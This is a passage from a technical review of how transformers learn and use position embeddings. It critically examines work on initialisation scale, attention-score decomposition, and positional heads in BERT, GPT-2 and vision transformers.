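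The distances between BERT's position vectors also have a correlation of only 0.168 with the Hellinger distances, so they reflect the order of positions better than differences in word frequency. This is not strong evidence against the theory, because BERT learned its position vectors mostly from pre-training on other text.

To compare encodings, Cirrincione defines the stress of a table as

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert - d_H(\mu_i,\mu_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_H(\mu_i,\mu_j)^2}.$$

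He says that stress lies between 0 and 1, but reports 272 for the sinusoidal table on SST-2 and 1,337 for a random one. A table that gives every position the same vector contains no position information, yet it scores exactly 1, far better than either. The problem is that Hellinger distances never exceed 1.41, while sinusoidal vectors of 768 numbers have a length of about 20. Stress would be more informative if one first rescaled each table to fit the Hellinger distances as well as possible.

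A table with enough columns can reproduce these distances exactly. Cirrincione's formula gives the ordinary straight-line distance between the vectors $\sqrt{\mu}$ and $\sqrt{\nu}$, and any $n$ points fit exactly into $n-1$ dimensions. In his own results, with 128 positions and 768 dimensions, the stress of the constructed table is about zero. He nevertheless argues that no table can be exact in general, because probability distributions lie on a curved surface, but that argument applies to distances measured along the surface, not to straight-line distances. A table of GPT-2's size might fall short because it has 1,024 positions and only 768 columns.

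### A proof for a simplified vision transformer

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, study the training process rather than the best possible table. They divide the $D$ patches of an artificial image into groups of equal size. In one randomly chosen group, every patch contains the same feature, with a positive or negative sign that determines the label. Some patches elsewhere contain the feature with random signs. A model that only adds up the features over the whole image mislabels at least one image in eight, because the random signs can outweigh the sign that determines the label.

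The model is a one-layer transformer whose attention depends only on position. For each patch, it averages the feature over the image using that patch's attention weights, raises the average to an odd power, and then adds up the results across patches. If each patch attends mainly to its own group, raising the average to a power makes a group whose features share the same sign stand out from scattered random signs.

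Jelassi and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution. At the start of training, the attention scores between different patches are all close to zero. Scores within a group then grow faster than scores between groups, until each patch's highest scores are exactly those for its own group. They call this patch association. They also construct a transformer that gets the labels right without patch association, so the grouping comes from the training process.

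The theorem requires small groups, noise orthogonal to the feature, and a very large number of patches. Its most important simplification is to fix the query and key matrices at the identity, so that the scores equal the dot products of the position vectors, and then let gradient descent adjust the scores directly. A real model has to change the scores by changing the position vectors and other weights.

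The result is also a set of groups rather than a grid. In the idealised version of the proof, all pairs within a group share one score and all pairs from different groups share another, so adjacent groups are no more similar than groups at opposite corners. PCA of such a table would show clusters without waves. Reproducing the gradual decline in similarity found in real position tables would probably require a dataset with overlapping groups.

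In experiments closer to practice, Jelassi and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, after rearranging the blocks of every image in the same way. The position similarities looked disorderly, but undoing the rearrangement revealed local patterns, as one would expect of a model with no built-in information about which patches are neighbours. They also trained an ImageNet model with purely positional attention, which reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ordinary attention.

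Another of their experiments shows that a model can solve a spatial task without its position vectors forming a spatial pattern. They filled the patches with independent random noise and computed each label from groups of neighbouring patches. A one-layer vision transformer reached a low test error, but the similarities between its position vectors looked random. In photographs, unlike in these noise images, neighbouring patches resemble each other, and that resemblance may produce the grid pattern seen in trained position vectors.

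## Training with a known layout: the effect of initialisation

A puzzle on a grid has a known layout, so its designer can flatten the grid into a list, train a model on the list and check whether the grid can be recovered from the trained position table. English text and photographs don't allow this check, because nobody knows what geometry a position table should have after training on them. *The Importance of Positional Encoding Initialization in Transformers for Relational Reasoning* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2024) reports this grid test for different values of the initialisation scale σ, the spread of the random numbers from which the position table starts. A 2025 revision, under a new title, added two experiments, one on a simulated network and one on brain recordings.

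### The puzzle

Each puzzle is a simplified Sudoku, a 4 by 4 grid in which each of four shapes appears exactly once in every row and column. The solver sees some of the shapes and has to name the one that belongs in a marked square. The easiest puzzles require information from one row or column, and the hardest require combining information from three.

The model is a small transformer with four layers, one attention head and vectors of 160 numbers. It receives the 16 squares as a flat list, row by row. It has no causal mask, so the position table is its only source of information about the layout.

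Ito and colleagues trained the model on 8,000 generated puzzles and tested it on 108 others, which 60 people had solved in an earlier study. They trained 15 models, with different random seeds, for each of 20 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.0.

### Rich and lazy training

They varied σ because earlier theory had linked the size of a network's starting weights to what it learns. Large starting weights can fit the training data with tiny relative changes, which leaves the network's internal features close to their random start. Theorists call this lazy training. Small starting weights have to change a great deal to fit the data, so the data shape the features, which is called rich training or feature learning.

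A model with only two weights shows the difference. Let its output be $f = a^2 - b^2$, start both weights at $\alpha$, and train the output towards 1. Gradient descent with very small steps raises $a$ and lowers $b$ while keeping their product fixed, so training ends where

$$a^2 - b^2 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad ab = \alpha^2.$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the weights end at 10.025 and 9.975, each within about 0.25% of its starting value. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they end at about 1 and 0.01. Both models fit the data equally well, but only the second model's weights show which of the two matters.

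By analogy, a position table with a large σ should keep its random arrangement, and one with a small σ should take on the layout of the puzzle. The analogy is loose, because the theory scales all of a network's weights and Ito and colleagues scale only the position table. Raising σ therefore also makes the position embeddings larger relative to content. If we ignore normalisation, the purely positional term of the attention score grows with σ², so doubling σ quadruples the random differences that this term creates between squares at the start of training. Poor results at a large σ could come from these larger differences as well as from lazy training.

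### How accuracy depends on σ

For every σ, the models solved all or nearly all of the training puzzles, but their accuracy on the test puzzles differed widely. Guessing among four shapes would give 25%.

| σ | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with weight decay | Similarity of attention maps to the 2D model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.5% | 99.6% | 0.836 |
| 0.2 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.838 |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 99.3% | 0.748 |
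| 1.0 | 89.4% | 99.3% | 0.685 |
| 1.5 | 61.6% | 98.5% | 0.657 |
| 2.0 | 37.7% | 58.6% | 0.577 |

Without weight decay, accuracy stays above 91% for every σ from 0.1 to 0.8, drops slightly by 1.0 and then falls steeply. Training therefore seems to work across a wide range of scales up to a limit, rather than improving steadily as σ gets smaller. The difference in accuracy between 0.2 and 1.0 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The dip from 0.2 to 0.1 is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

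At even smaller scales, accuracy does eventually drop, to 83.6% at σ = 0.05 and 58.8% at σ = 0.01. Ito and colleagues attribute the drop to the optimiser, Adam, which rescales each weight's updates according to the recent size of its gradients. Plain gradient descent reached 94.1% and 88.5% at the same two scales. But those runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and their accuracy was still lowest at σ = 0.01, so Adam may not be the whole explanation.

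Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, had a larger effect. It reduced the accuracy gap between σ = 0.2 and σ = 1.0 from 6.2 percentage points to 0.2, which is less than one puzzle in 108. Weight decay gradually removes any part of the random start that training does not maintain, so this result fits the idea that leftover random numbers reduce accuracy. With this common training setting, σ = 1 barely reduces accuracy on this task, although accuracy still fell sharply for σ above 1.6.

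Models with two or four attention heads mostly generalised worse, including those using the learned table with σ = 0.2. Ito and colleagues suggest that this is because extra heads add free parameters. But the standard design splits a fixed width across the heads, so extra heads add no parameters. The explanation works only if each head had its own full-width matrices.

### Comparison with other encodings

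Ito and colleagues use a two-dimensional sinusoidal table as the correct answer. Half of each vector encodes the square's row and the other half its column, both using the formula from Vaswani and colleagues.

| Position signal | Test accuracy | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal, by row and column (2D) | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Learned, σ = 0.2 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Relative | 92.0% | 96.5% |
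| Random, not trained | 88.8% | 98.7% |
| Rotary | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Sinusoidal, by place in the list (1D) | 78.1% | 87.2% |
| None | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| None, with causal mask | 31.4% | 35.2% |

The gap between the learned table and the 2D table is within the noise. The learned table's lead over relative encoding is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.03 suggests, because Ito and colleagues chose σ = 0.2 as the best of 20 values on the same 108 puzzles and did not tune the other encodings this way. The five smallest values of σ average 94.0%, two points above relative encoding. The relative, rotary and 1D encodings are also at a disadvantage because they measure distance along the list, where square 4 is next to square 5.

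The random encoding has no trainable parameters. If it is a frozen table of random vectors, as the description suggests, the model can solve almost all the puzzles without any grid structure in the table. In that case, the random arrangement of the vectors is not enough to explain why accuracy drops to 38% at σ = 2.0. The magnitude of the vectors may matter more.

The causal mask did not make up for a missing position signal here, although it does in language models. With weight decay, the masked model fitted 99.9% of the training puzzles but solved only 35% of the test puzzles.

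### Does the learned table contain the grid?

Ito and colleagues compared each learned model with the 2D model by computing the cosine similarity of their attention maps and the L2 distance between their position tables after Procrustes alignment. Across the 20 values of σ, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the similarity and −0.98 with the distance. They conclude that a small σ helps a model discover the true layout, and that how closely the model matches that layout predicts how well it generalises.

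These correlations are much weaker evidence than they appear. The 20 points differ in only one setting, σ, and σ has a rank correlation of −0.96 with accuracy. Almost any quantity that changes steadily with σ would therefore have a correlation of about that size, whether or not it affected accuracy. Comparing the 15 seeds at a single σ would be a better test. At σ = 1.5, their accuracies have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so there is plenty of variation to explain.

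Because Ito and colleagues did not rescale the tables, vector length alone could produce much of the correlation with distance. For a random table that has had no training, the expected distance $D$ from the 2D table is roughly

$$D^2 \approx 2560\,\sigma^2 + 1280 - 1400\,\sigma.$$

The first term is the squared size of a random table with 16 rows and 160 columns, the second is the squared size of the sinusoidal table, and the third is the reduction that the best rotation achieves. The formula gives distances of about 33 at σ = 0.2, 49 at 1.0 and 93 at 2.0.

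These untrained distances have a rank correlation of −0.98 with the accuracy that the models reach after training, the same as the published figure. Training changes the tables, so the calculation does not prove that the published correlation is an artefact. It does show that the correlation could look the same if the tables had learned nothing. (The formula in the paper makes σ the variance, although the text calls it the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the untrained correlation is −0.96.)

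The sinusoidal table is also a poor reference. Its slower waves barely change between the first row and the fourth, so all 16 vectors share a large component, which accounts for about nine tenths of the table's squared size. A table that gave every square the same vector would contain no position information, yet its distance from the reference could be as low as 12. Centring and rescaling the tables would remove both problems.

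The attention maps do not have the length problem, and they are the closest thing to a scale-free check in this experiment. But their similarity also needs a baseline. The puzzle's rule connects each square to its own row and column, which together contain 7 of the 16 squares. A map that spreads attention evenly over those 7 has a cosine similarity of 0.66 with one that spreads it evenly over all 16. The similarity of 0.685 at σ = 1.0 is therefore hard to distinguish from what a model with no preference among squares might get, though 0.838 at σ = 0.2 is more convincing.

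Similar attention maps do not guarantee similar accuracy either. The 1D sinusoidal table produced attention maps closer to the 2D model's than any other encoding did, but its accuracy was only 78.1%.

A model also cannot learn part of the grid's layout from these puzzles. Swapping two rows of a completed puzzle gives another valid one, as does swapping two columns or exchanging rows with columns. There are 1,152 such rearrangements of the squares. If the generator treats all rows alike, the training data contains no evidence that row 2 lies between rows 1 and 3.

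Training can show the model at most which squares share a row or a column, as in the 3 by 3 grid table used earlier. The sinusoidal reference also encodes order: the squared distance between rows 1 and 4 is about six times that between rows 1 and 2. A cosine map of the learned table would therefore be easier to interpret than the table's distance from this reference. If the model learns the layout, the map should show crosses whose arms do not fade with distance.

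### Clusters in a simulated network

In the second experiment, the layout is the grouping of a network's 15 nodes into three clusters. Ito and colleagues simulated the network's activity, hid the activity of some nodes and trained the model to predict it from the rest. Each token contains only a node's activity, so only the position vector identifies the node. Activity in one node helps to predict activity in others of the same cluster, so treating them alike can improve the model's predictions.

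*Learning interpretable positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, a poster by Ito, Cocchi and colleagues, reports that the cosine distances between learned vectors reproduced the clusters when σ was 0.1 but not when it was 1.0. Cosine distance ignores vector length, so the main objection to the L2 distance does not apply here.

It is still unclear whether the model with the larger σ failed to learn the clusters. Suppose that training adds the same vector $c$, with a squared length of 1.6, to every node in a cluster and leaves the random start in place. If the vectors have 160 numbers, the random part has a squared length of about $160\sigma^2$, and the cosine similarity of two nodes in the cluster is

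$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + 160\,\sigma^2}.$$

This is 0.5 for σ = 0.1 and 0.01 for σ = 1.0. Training changed both tables in exactly the same way, but the random starting values hide the change in the second. The model could still use the clusters, because its query and key matrices can pick out the direction of $c$. Anyone training a model from scratch could easily check for hidden changes like this by subtracting the starting table from the trained one.

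### Networks of brain regions

The third experiment uses brain scans of 100 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. Each of 360 brain regions is a token, and the model predicts the activity of hidden regions from the activity of visible ones. The main version hides half of the regions during training. A learned table with a small σ gave the lowest error on test data.

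Ito and colleagues then checked whether the learned vectors grouped the regions into 12 known functional networks, such as the visual and language networks. They rescaled the distances between vectors to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted them from 1 to get a closeness $W_{ij}$ for each pair of regions. Their modularity score is

$$Q = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i,j}\Big(W_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{l}\Big)\,\delta_{ij},$$

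where $k_i$ is the total closeness of region $i$ to all regions, $l$ is the sum of all the closeness values, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for two regions in the same network and 0 otherwise. The term $k_ik_j/l$ is the closeness one would expect from the two regions' totals alone.

The score is 0 if all regions are equally close. With three networks of equal size, it reaches 2/3 when closeness is 1 within networks and 0 between them. Rescaling the distances makes the score independent of the vectors' overall length but sensitive to outliers. A single region far from all the others would make the rest look close together and push the score towards 0.

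Tables with a small σ had higher modularity, but the interpretation depends on how the code measured distance. In the diagram on the poster by Ito and colleagues, a Procrustes step aligns the dimensions of two regions' vectors before the distance between them is calculated. If the code stores each vector as a row, the distance after alignment is just the difference between the two vectors' lengths, as explained earlier. If it stores each vector as a column, alignment can only change a vector's sign, so the result is either the ordinary distance or the distance to the negative of the other vector. The diagram fits the row version better, and in that case the score measures only whether regions in the same network have vectors of similar length.

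Vector length alone could also explain why a small σ gives a higher score. The lengths of random vectors vary by about $\sigma/\sqrt2$, which is 0.07 for σ = 0.1 and 0.7 for σ = 1.0. Differences in length that come from training would stand out at σ = 0.1 but could be lost in the random variation at σ = 1.0. Regions in one network might end up with vectors of similar length because their signals are about equally strong. Repeating the analysis with ordinary or cosine distances would show whether length explains the higher score.

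Neuroscientists define functional networks by grouping brain regions whose activity rises and falls together, and different methods produce different maps. A model that predicts hidden activity from visible activity learns from the same correlations, so the networks are also not an independent ground truth. If the model's position vectors match the networks, the vectors reflect shared activity, which need not correspond to where the regions lie in the brain. Clustering the correlations directly would be a useful baseline.

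### How published models start

Ito and colleagues call σ = 1 the default. It is the default for embedding layers in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. It also appears in teaching material, such as an AI Summer tutorial that fills a position table with draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

Well-known models use a much smaller initial σ. GPT-2's code uses 0.01, and BERT and ViT usually use 0.02. Cirrincione's BERT experiment is consistent with 0.02, since random 768-dimensional vectors with that σ are about 0.78 apart on average, and the smallest distance he found before training was 0.70.

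These scales are well below the puzzle model's optimum of 0.2, even after allowing for the number of columns. A starting vector is about 0.28 long in GPT-2 and 0.55 in BERT or ViT-B/16, compared with 2.5 in the puzzle model at σ = 0.2 and 12.6 at σ = 1.0. The puzzle model did badly at σ = 0.01 with Adam, yet models that start at such scales and train with similar optimisers generalise well. The best scale must therefore depend on other settings, probably including the size of the token embeddings, the learning rate and the length of training. Ito and colleagues also say it is unclear how the best σ depends on the task and architecture.

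The comparison between σ = 0.2 and σ = 1.0 therefore has little bearing on GPT-2, BERT or ViT, none of which is initialised with σ near 1. It is more relevant to people who build their own models with the library's default initialisation. If such a model's position table looks random, the starting values may be obscuring a pattern learned from the task.

Even when σ is low, the data may not reshape the table. The smallest distance in Cirrincione's table barely changed during training. An initialisation is small only relative to how far training moves the vectors.

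### When the task determines the arrangement

A much smaller model shows how a task can force position vectors into order. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, one head and two-dimensional vectors, so that every internal state can be plotted without PCA. Its input is a sequence of up to eight tokens, each either a plus sign or a whole number from 0 to 10. After a plus sign, the next token must be the most recent even number.

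The model learned this rule almost perfectly. Its eight position vectors started at random and gradually moved into order, from position 0 at the bottom to position 7 at the top.

The attention scores show how this model uses the order in its position table. The query of a plus sign scores even numbers above odd ones and later positions above earlier ones. The causal mask removes everything after the plus sign, so the most recent even number has the highest remaining score. Mahajne and Moldwin trained only one model with one seed, and they point out that other seeds might produce different arrangements.

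The small number of dimensions probably matters a great deal. The model can favour later positions only if the eight vectors appear in the right order along some direction. Eight random points in a plane appear in only 56 of the 40,320 possible orders when projected onto every direction, so a random table has a suitable direction with a probability of 1 in 720, and training almost always has to move the vectors.

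For any ordering of eight random points in seven or more dimensions, there is a direction along which the points fall in that order. A model with 160 or 768 dimensions could therefore find the order in its random starting table by adjusting only its query and key matrices, and no ladder would need to form.

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, tested more directly whether a task produces geometry. They gave each of 60 nodes in a graph its own token and trained an eight-layer transformer to name a node that follows the one in its input. The vectors stand for nodes, not positions, but the problem is similar because the model receives only arbitrary labels and must learn the links between them from the training data. They measured the rank correlation between distances in the last layer and the number of steps between nodes in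 the graph.

| Graph | Rank correlation with graph distance |
|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.04 |
| One-way cycle | 0.04 |
| Each node has three links | 0.33 |
| Small world: local links plus a few random shortcuts | 0.63 |

The models predicted a valid successor at least 99.9% of the time on all four graphs. A model can therefore memorise a chain without arranging its nodes in a line. The pattern was similar when the models were given walks of several steps instead of single nodes.

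Reddy and colleagues argue that geometry emerges when the graph and the task together make nodes hard to interchange. If many arrangements solve the task equally well, training does not favour the one that matches the graph.

One of their results does not fit the symmetry part of this argument. They also tested a ring in which each node links to its two nearest neighbours on either side. Every node in this ring can take the place of any other, yet the correlation was 0.56. Adding random shortcuts removed the symmetry but raised the correlation only to about 0.63.

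Overlap between the nodes' successors, which Reddy and colleagues also discuss, explains the results better. In a one-way chain or cycle, no two nodes share a successor, so training does not push any two of them towards similar vectors. In the ring, adjacent nodes share two of their four neighbours, so the correct predictions for them are similar. Even a model with only an embedding table and a single linear layer reached a correlation of 0.55 on the small-world graph, and none of the architectures they tried learned any geometry from the chain.

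The same reasoning suggests that neighbouring positions will get similar vectors when they play similar roles in the model's predictions. Adjacent patches of a photograph usually play similar roles, but adjacent digits in Song and Zhong's addition problems do not. In the Latin square puzzle, squares in the same row share a constraint, but adjacent rows have no more in common than distant ones.

Extra dimensions can weaken the geometry when the task favours it only slightly. On the graph with three links per node, the correlation fell from 0.62 with 32-dimensional vectors to 0.28 with 256-dimensional vectors. On the small-world graph, it stayed between 0.62 and 0.65.

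## What attention maps show about position

A model's query and key matrices can extract an order from random position vectors. Such a model attends by position even though its position table looks like noise, and the order is visible only in its attention maps. However, these maps are hard to interpret because each attention weight reflects both position and content.

### Four terms in each score

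As shown earlier, the first-layer score of token $i$ for token $j$ is a sum of four terms. Here $x_i$ is the content of token $i$, $p_i$ is its position vector and $M = W_QW_K^\top$.

| Term | Name | What it could express |
|---|---|---|
| $x_iMx_j^\top$ | Content-content | A pronoun attends to names, wherever they stand |
| $x_iMp_j^\top$ | Content-position | A question mark attends to the start of the text |
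| $p_iMx_j^\top$ | Position-content | Patches in the top row attend to sky |
| $p_iMp_j^\top$ | Position-position | Every token attends to the one before it |

In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) plotted the four terms for a batch of sentences in a trained BERT, and the two mixed terms looked uniform. They argue that a word has little to do with its absolute position, and they built a model that drops the mixed terms and uses separate query and key matrices for position. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a set of language tests, compared with 82.96 for ordinary BERT. More than half of the gain came from a single test of whether sentences are grammatical. The new model also treated the class token differently, so the result does not show that the mixed terms were harmful.

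Averaging can also make a strong term look uniform in a plot. A mixed term that is +2 for half of the sentences and −2 for the other half averages zero, but it multiplies the weight before normalisation by about 7 in the first half and divides it by about 7 in the second. The same caution applies to the argument by Shi and colleagues that the mixed terms are small on average.

*DeBERTa* (2020), a later relative of BERT, keeps both mixed terms and drops the position-position term. Its position vectors represent offsets, so a mixed term can, for example, make a word attend more to the word right after it. Ke and colleagues see no contradiction with their finding, which concerns absolute positions.

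Softmax then exponentiates the scores, so terms that add in the score multiply in the attention map. It also divides by the row's total, which cancels anything that adds the same amount to every score in a row. For example, if all keys share a component $m$, the term $p_iMm^\top$ is the same for every $j$ and does not affect the map. If all queries share $m$, the corresponding term $mMp_j^\top$ varies with $j$, so it remains and makes every token favour the same positions.

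### A head that attends to the previous token

A small example shows how the position-position term can produce a clean pattern. Put eight positions on a circle, with $p_t = (\cos\omega t, \sin\omega t)$ and $\omega = 45°$, and ignore content. Let $M$ rotate every vector back by one step, so that $p_iM = p_{i-1}$. The score is

$$p_iMp_j^\top = p_{i-1}\cdot p_j = \cos\big(\omega(i-1-j)\big),$$

which is largest when $j = i-1$. Multiplying $M$ by a factor $\beta$ scales all the scores, and softmax turns them into these weights:

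| Token attended to | Score divided by β | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i-1$ (previous) | 1 | 26.8% | 90.3% |
| $i$ and $i-2$ | 0.71 | 20.0% each | 4.8% each |
| $i+1$ and $i-3$ | 0 | 9.9% each | 0.004% each |
| $i+2$ and $i-4$ | −0.71 | 4.9% each | about 0 |
| $i+3$ | −1 | 3.6% | about 0 |

The weak head blurs its attention over half the circle, and the strong one almost copies the previous token. Their position tables are identical. Content can also override the weak head much more easily. The token at $i+3$ overtakes the previous one if its content score is more than 2 higher in the weak head, but it needs a lead of more than 20 in the strong one. (Because the circle closes, the first token attends most to the last. A causal mask would prevent that.)

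A different matrix gives a different map from the same table. If $M$ rotates by half a turn, each token attends to the opposite side of the circle. If $M$ is zero, every token gets 12.5% of the attention and the map doesn't show the circle at all. If $M$ is symmetric, the score from token $i$ to token $j$ always equals the score from $j$ to $i$, so a head whose scores depend only on offset must score the previous and next tokens equally.

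A disordered set of position vectors can produce the same tidy map. Eight random vectors in 768 dimensions are linearly independent, so some matrix $B$ with two columns sends each of them to its point on the circle. A head with the matrix $BMB^\top$ then has exactly the scores in the table above. The same construction works for 512 random vectors, so a previous-token head in BERT does not imply that BERT's position vectors are in order. Many combinations of position vectors and head matrix give the same map.

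### Positional heads in language models

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 passages of up to 128 tokens and averaged the attention maps for each of its 144 heads across the passages. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Attention spread evenly over 128 tokens would give each token less than 1%.

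*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) calls a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. Both heads in the circle example meet this definition, but only the strong one puts more than half of its attention on the previous token. The positional heads in the paper's translation models were strong, with a largest weight that averaged more than 0.8.

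They also tested whether these heads matter. They attached a gate to each of the 48 heads in the part of the model that reads the source sentence, and continued training with a penalty on open gates. With only 10 heads left, an English-Russian model lost no more than 0.15 points of BLEU, a score for translation quality. Positional heads and heads that follow grammatical relations were removed last. Some of the surviving heads took on new roles during the continued training, so the experiment is better evidence that attending to neighbours helps translation than it is of what any one head did before. It is also weak evidence about learned position embeddings, because these models followed the base design of Vaswani and colleagues, which uses the sinusoidal formula.

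An attention head that appears to track grammar may only be tracking position, since grammatically related words are often adjacent. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset. One head links a noun used as a modifier to the noun it modifies with 70.4% accuracy, but always picking the next word achieves 70.2%. Another head links determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, while the best fixed offset achieves only 51.7%, so this head must use content.

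An attention map shows where a head attends but not what information it passes on, so a head that looks purely positional may also encode grammatical information. *exBERT* (2019), a tool for exploring BERT's heads, includes a search for words that a given head represents in similar ways. When the search started from the word "of" in one early head, all 50 matches attended to the next word. But the matches also shared a part of speech with "of", and the head was sensitive to whether the following word was a possessive such as "his".

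Song and Zhong split the hidden states in GPT-2 into position and content and computed the terms of the attention score separately to find out which term produces a pattern. Attention to neighbouring tokens came mainly from the position-position term. Attention to an identical token earlier in the text, or to the token after it, came from the content-content term. This method gives much better evidence that a head works by position than an attention map does.

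Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, connects such heads directly to GPT-2's position table. He approximates the first-layer attention from token $n$ to token $j$ as

$$A_{nj} \approx \frac{k_j\,c_j}{\sum_m k_m\,c_m},$$

where $k_j$ depends on the position of token $j$ and $c_j$ on its content. Both also depend on the attending token, though $k_j$ does so only weakly. The factors $k_j$ form what he calls a positional kernel, the attention that a head would pay if all tokens were identical. The split is approximate because GPT-2 normalises the sum of the token and position vectors before computing keys. For the six heads he studied most closely, the approximation typically moves about 5% of the attention to the wrong tokens.

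The 12 heads in GPT-2's first layer have three kinds of kernel. Some concentrate on nearby tokens, some decay slowly with distance, and some are nearly uniform. The kernels keep roughly the same shape as the attending token moves along the text, so GPT-2 uses a table of absolute positions to attend by relative distance. This is evidence that the model uses the order in its table, at least in the first layer. The slowly decaying heads take a broad average of the preceding text, and some neurons in the feed-forward part of the same layer respond to the general character of that text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

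### Local, global and offset heads in vision transformers

For images, researchers often summarize a map by its attention distance, which is the average distance from a patch to all other patches, weighted by attention and then averaged over patches and images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches.

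In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how local or global attention heads were on 5,000 images. In models trained on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, and the highest had only global ones. Two large models trained on the much smaller ImageNet did not develop local heads in their early layers and also classified images much less accurately. Raghu and colleagues take this as a sign that early local attention matters for accuracy, but the comparison cannot show this directly because the amount of training data also affects what else a model learns.

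Attention distance is a weak test of whether a head uses position. Neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike, so a head that compares only content will also attend mostly nearby. A head that spreads attention evenly regardless of its input has an average distance of about half the image's width, which makes it look global.

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six vision transformers of the same size, trained in different ways. Before averaging the attention maps, the researchers shifted each one so that the attending patch was at the centre. Every model had heads that attend to a spot just above, below, left or right of the current patch. Similar content cannot explain a preference for the left over the right, since a patch resembles its left and right neighbours about equally. Content could contribute to a vertical preference, because a head that attends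 from ground to sky will usually attend upward. The horizontal heads are therefore stronger evidence of attention by position. One of the six models, BEiT, uses a relative encoding and has no learned position table, so heads can attend to these offsets without one.

Walmer and colleagues disagree with Raghu and colleagues about the order of local and global attention. In all six models Walmer's group studied, attention was more global in the first layers than around layers 3 to 6. Two models trained to reconstruct missing parts of images, BEiT and MAE, also had local heads in their last layers. The layers that attend locally therefore depend on training, and a finding from one model may not apply to another.

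When Walmer and colleagues averaged attention maps over 5,000 photographs, the class token's attention in the later layers of DINO and MoCo, both trained without labels, formed a blob in the middle of the image. These heads follow the main object, which photographers tend to put in the centre, so the blob isn't evidence of a preference for central positions. In the later layers of CLIP and of a model trained on labels, attention falls on a sparse set of patches that repeats across heads and layers. Walmer and colleagues see no spatial meaning in this pattern, but those heads probably do respond to particular positions, just not in a way that reflects the layout of the grid. If image content alone determined which patches receive attention, averaging over so many photographs should have blurred the pattern.

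### Measuring content and position in the scores

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* looks behind the maps at every layer of its two models, the supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. After splitting the hidden states into mean, position and content, it applies a singular value decomposition to each head's matrix,

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top.$$

In each mode $k$, a token with a large component along $u_k$ gives a high score to tokens with a large component along $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ sets the strength. In the circle example, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are 45 degrees apart because the head has to match each position with a different position.

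The method projects each component onto the two directions of a mode and records the squared size of the resulting scores, which the paper calls energy. Three components on each side give nine combinations, which the method reduces to six by averaging pairs such as content-position and position-content.

In both models, most of the energy comes from content, especially in the deeper layers. Content-content is the largest part, followed by content-position. DINOv2, which keeps its positions on a sheet at every layer, has more content-position energy throughout than the supervised model. Its energy is also spread over more modes, while a few modes dominate in the supervised model. The paper suggests that DINOv2 combines what an object part is with where it lies, and that this helps it recognise whole shapes.

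This is consistent with the view that mixed terms are small on average. Energy is squared, so positive and negative scores cannot cancel. A mixed term that is +2 for half of the inputs and −2 for the rest has an average of 0 and a mean square of 4.

Content may not dominate the maps as much as the energies suggest. The method measures scores before softmax, and some of that energy has no effect on attention. The mean-mean term adds the same amount to every score, so softmax cancels it. Softmax also cancels part of the content-content term, because the patches of one image usually share some content, such as an overall colour or scene, and the shared part of the keys shifts every score in a row equally. Subtracting each row's average before computing the energies would show how much of the energy affects attention.

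The paper also reports that heads and modes specialise. It plots each mode as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for the mean, position and content, and the points gather near the corners. Modes near the position corner respond to sweeps from left to right, gradients from top to bottom, or waves across the image. The waves are unsurprising because smooth position components produce them almost automatically.

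The degree of specialisation may depend on how the paper normalises the energies. According to its appendix, it divides each mode's energy by the total for the same head and type of interaction. For example, if a head has two modes with content energies of 50 and 50 and position energies of 0.9 and 0.1, the first mode's normalised values are 0.5 for content and 0.9 for position. That mode then appears to be mainly about position, although its content energy is more than 50 times its position energy. If the triangles use these normalised values, they show which modes account for most of a head's positional energy, and a mode near the position corner may still respond mostly to content.

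The paper is also inconsistent about heads. The main text says that whole heads specialise, so studying them one at a time is informative. The appendix says that single modes specialise rather than whole heads, and that different modes of one head have different functions. If the appendix is right, a head's map can be the sum of a positional pattern and a content pattern, and labels such as "positional head" describe only the stronger one.

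### Tokens that take most of the attention

Some patterns in attention maps have little to do with the content or position a viewer would expect them to reflect. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that a few patches in large vision transformers receive much attention although they show only plain background. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of patches have output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These long vectors appear partway through the network, and only after about a third of training.

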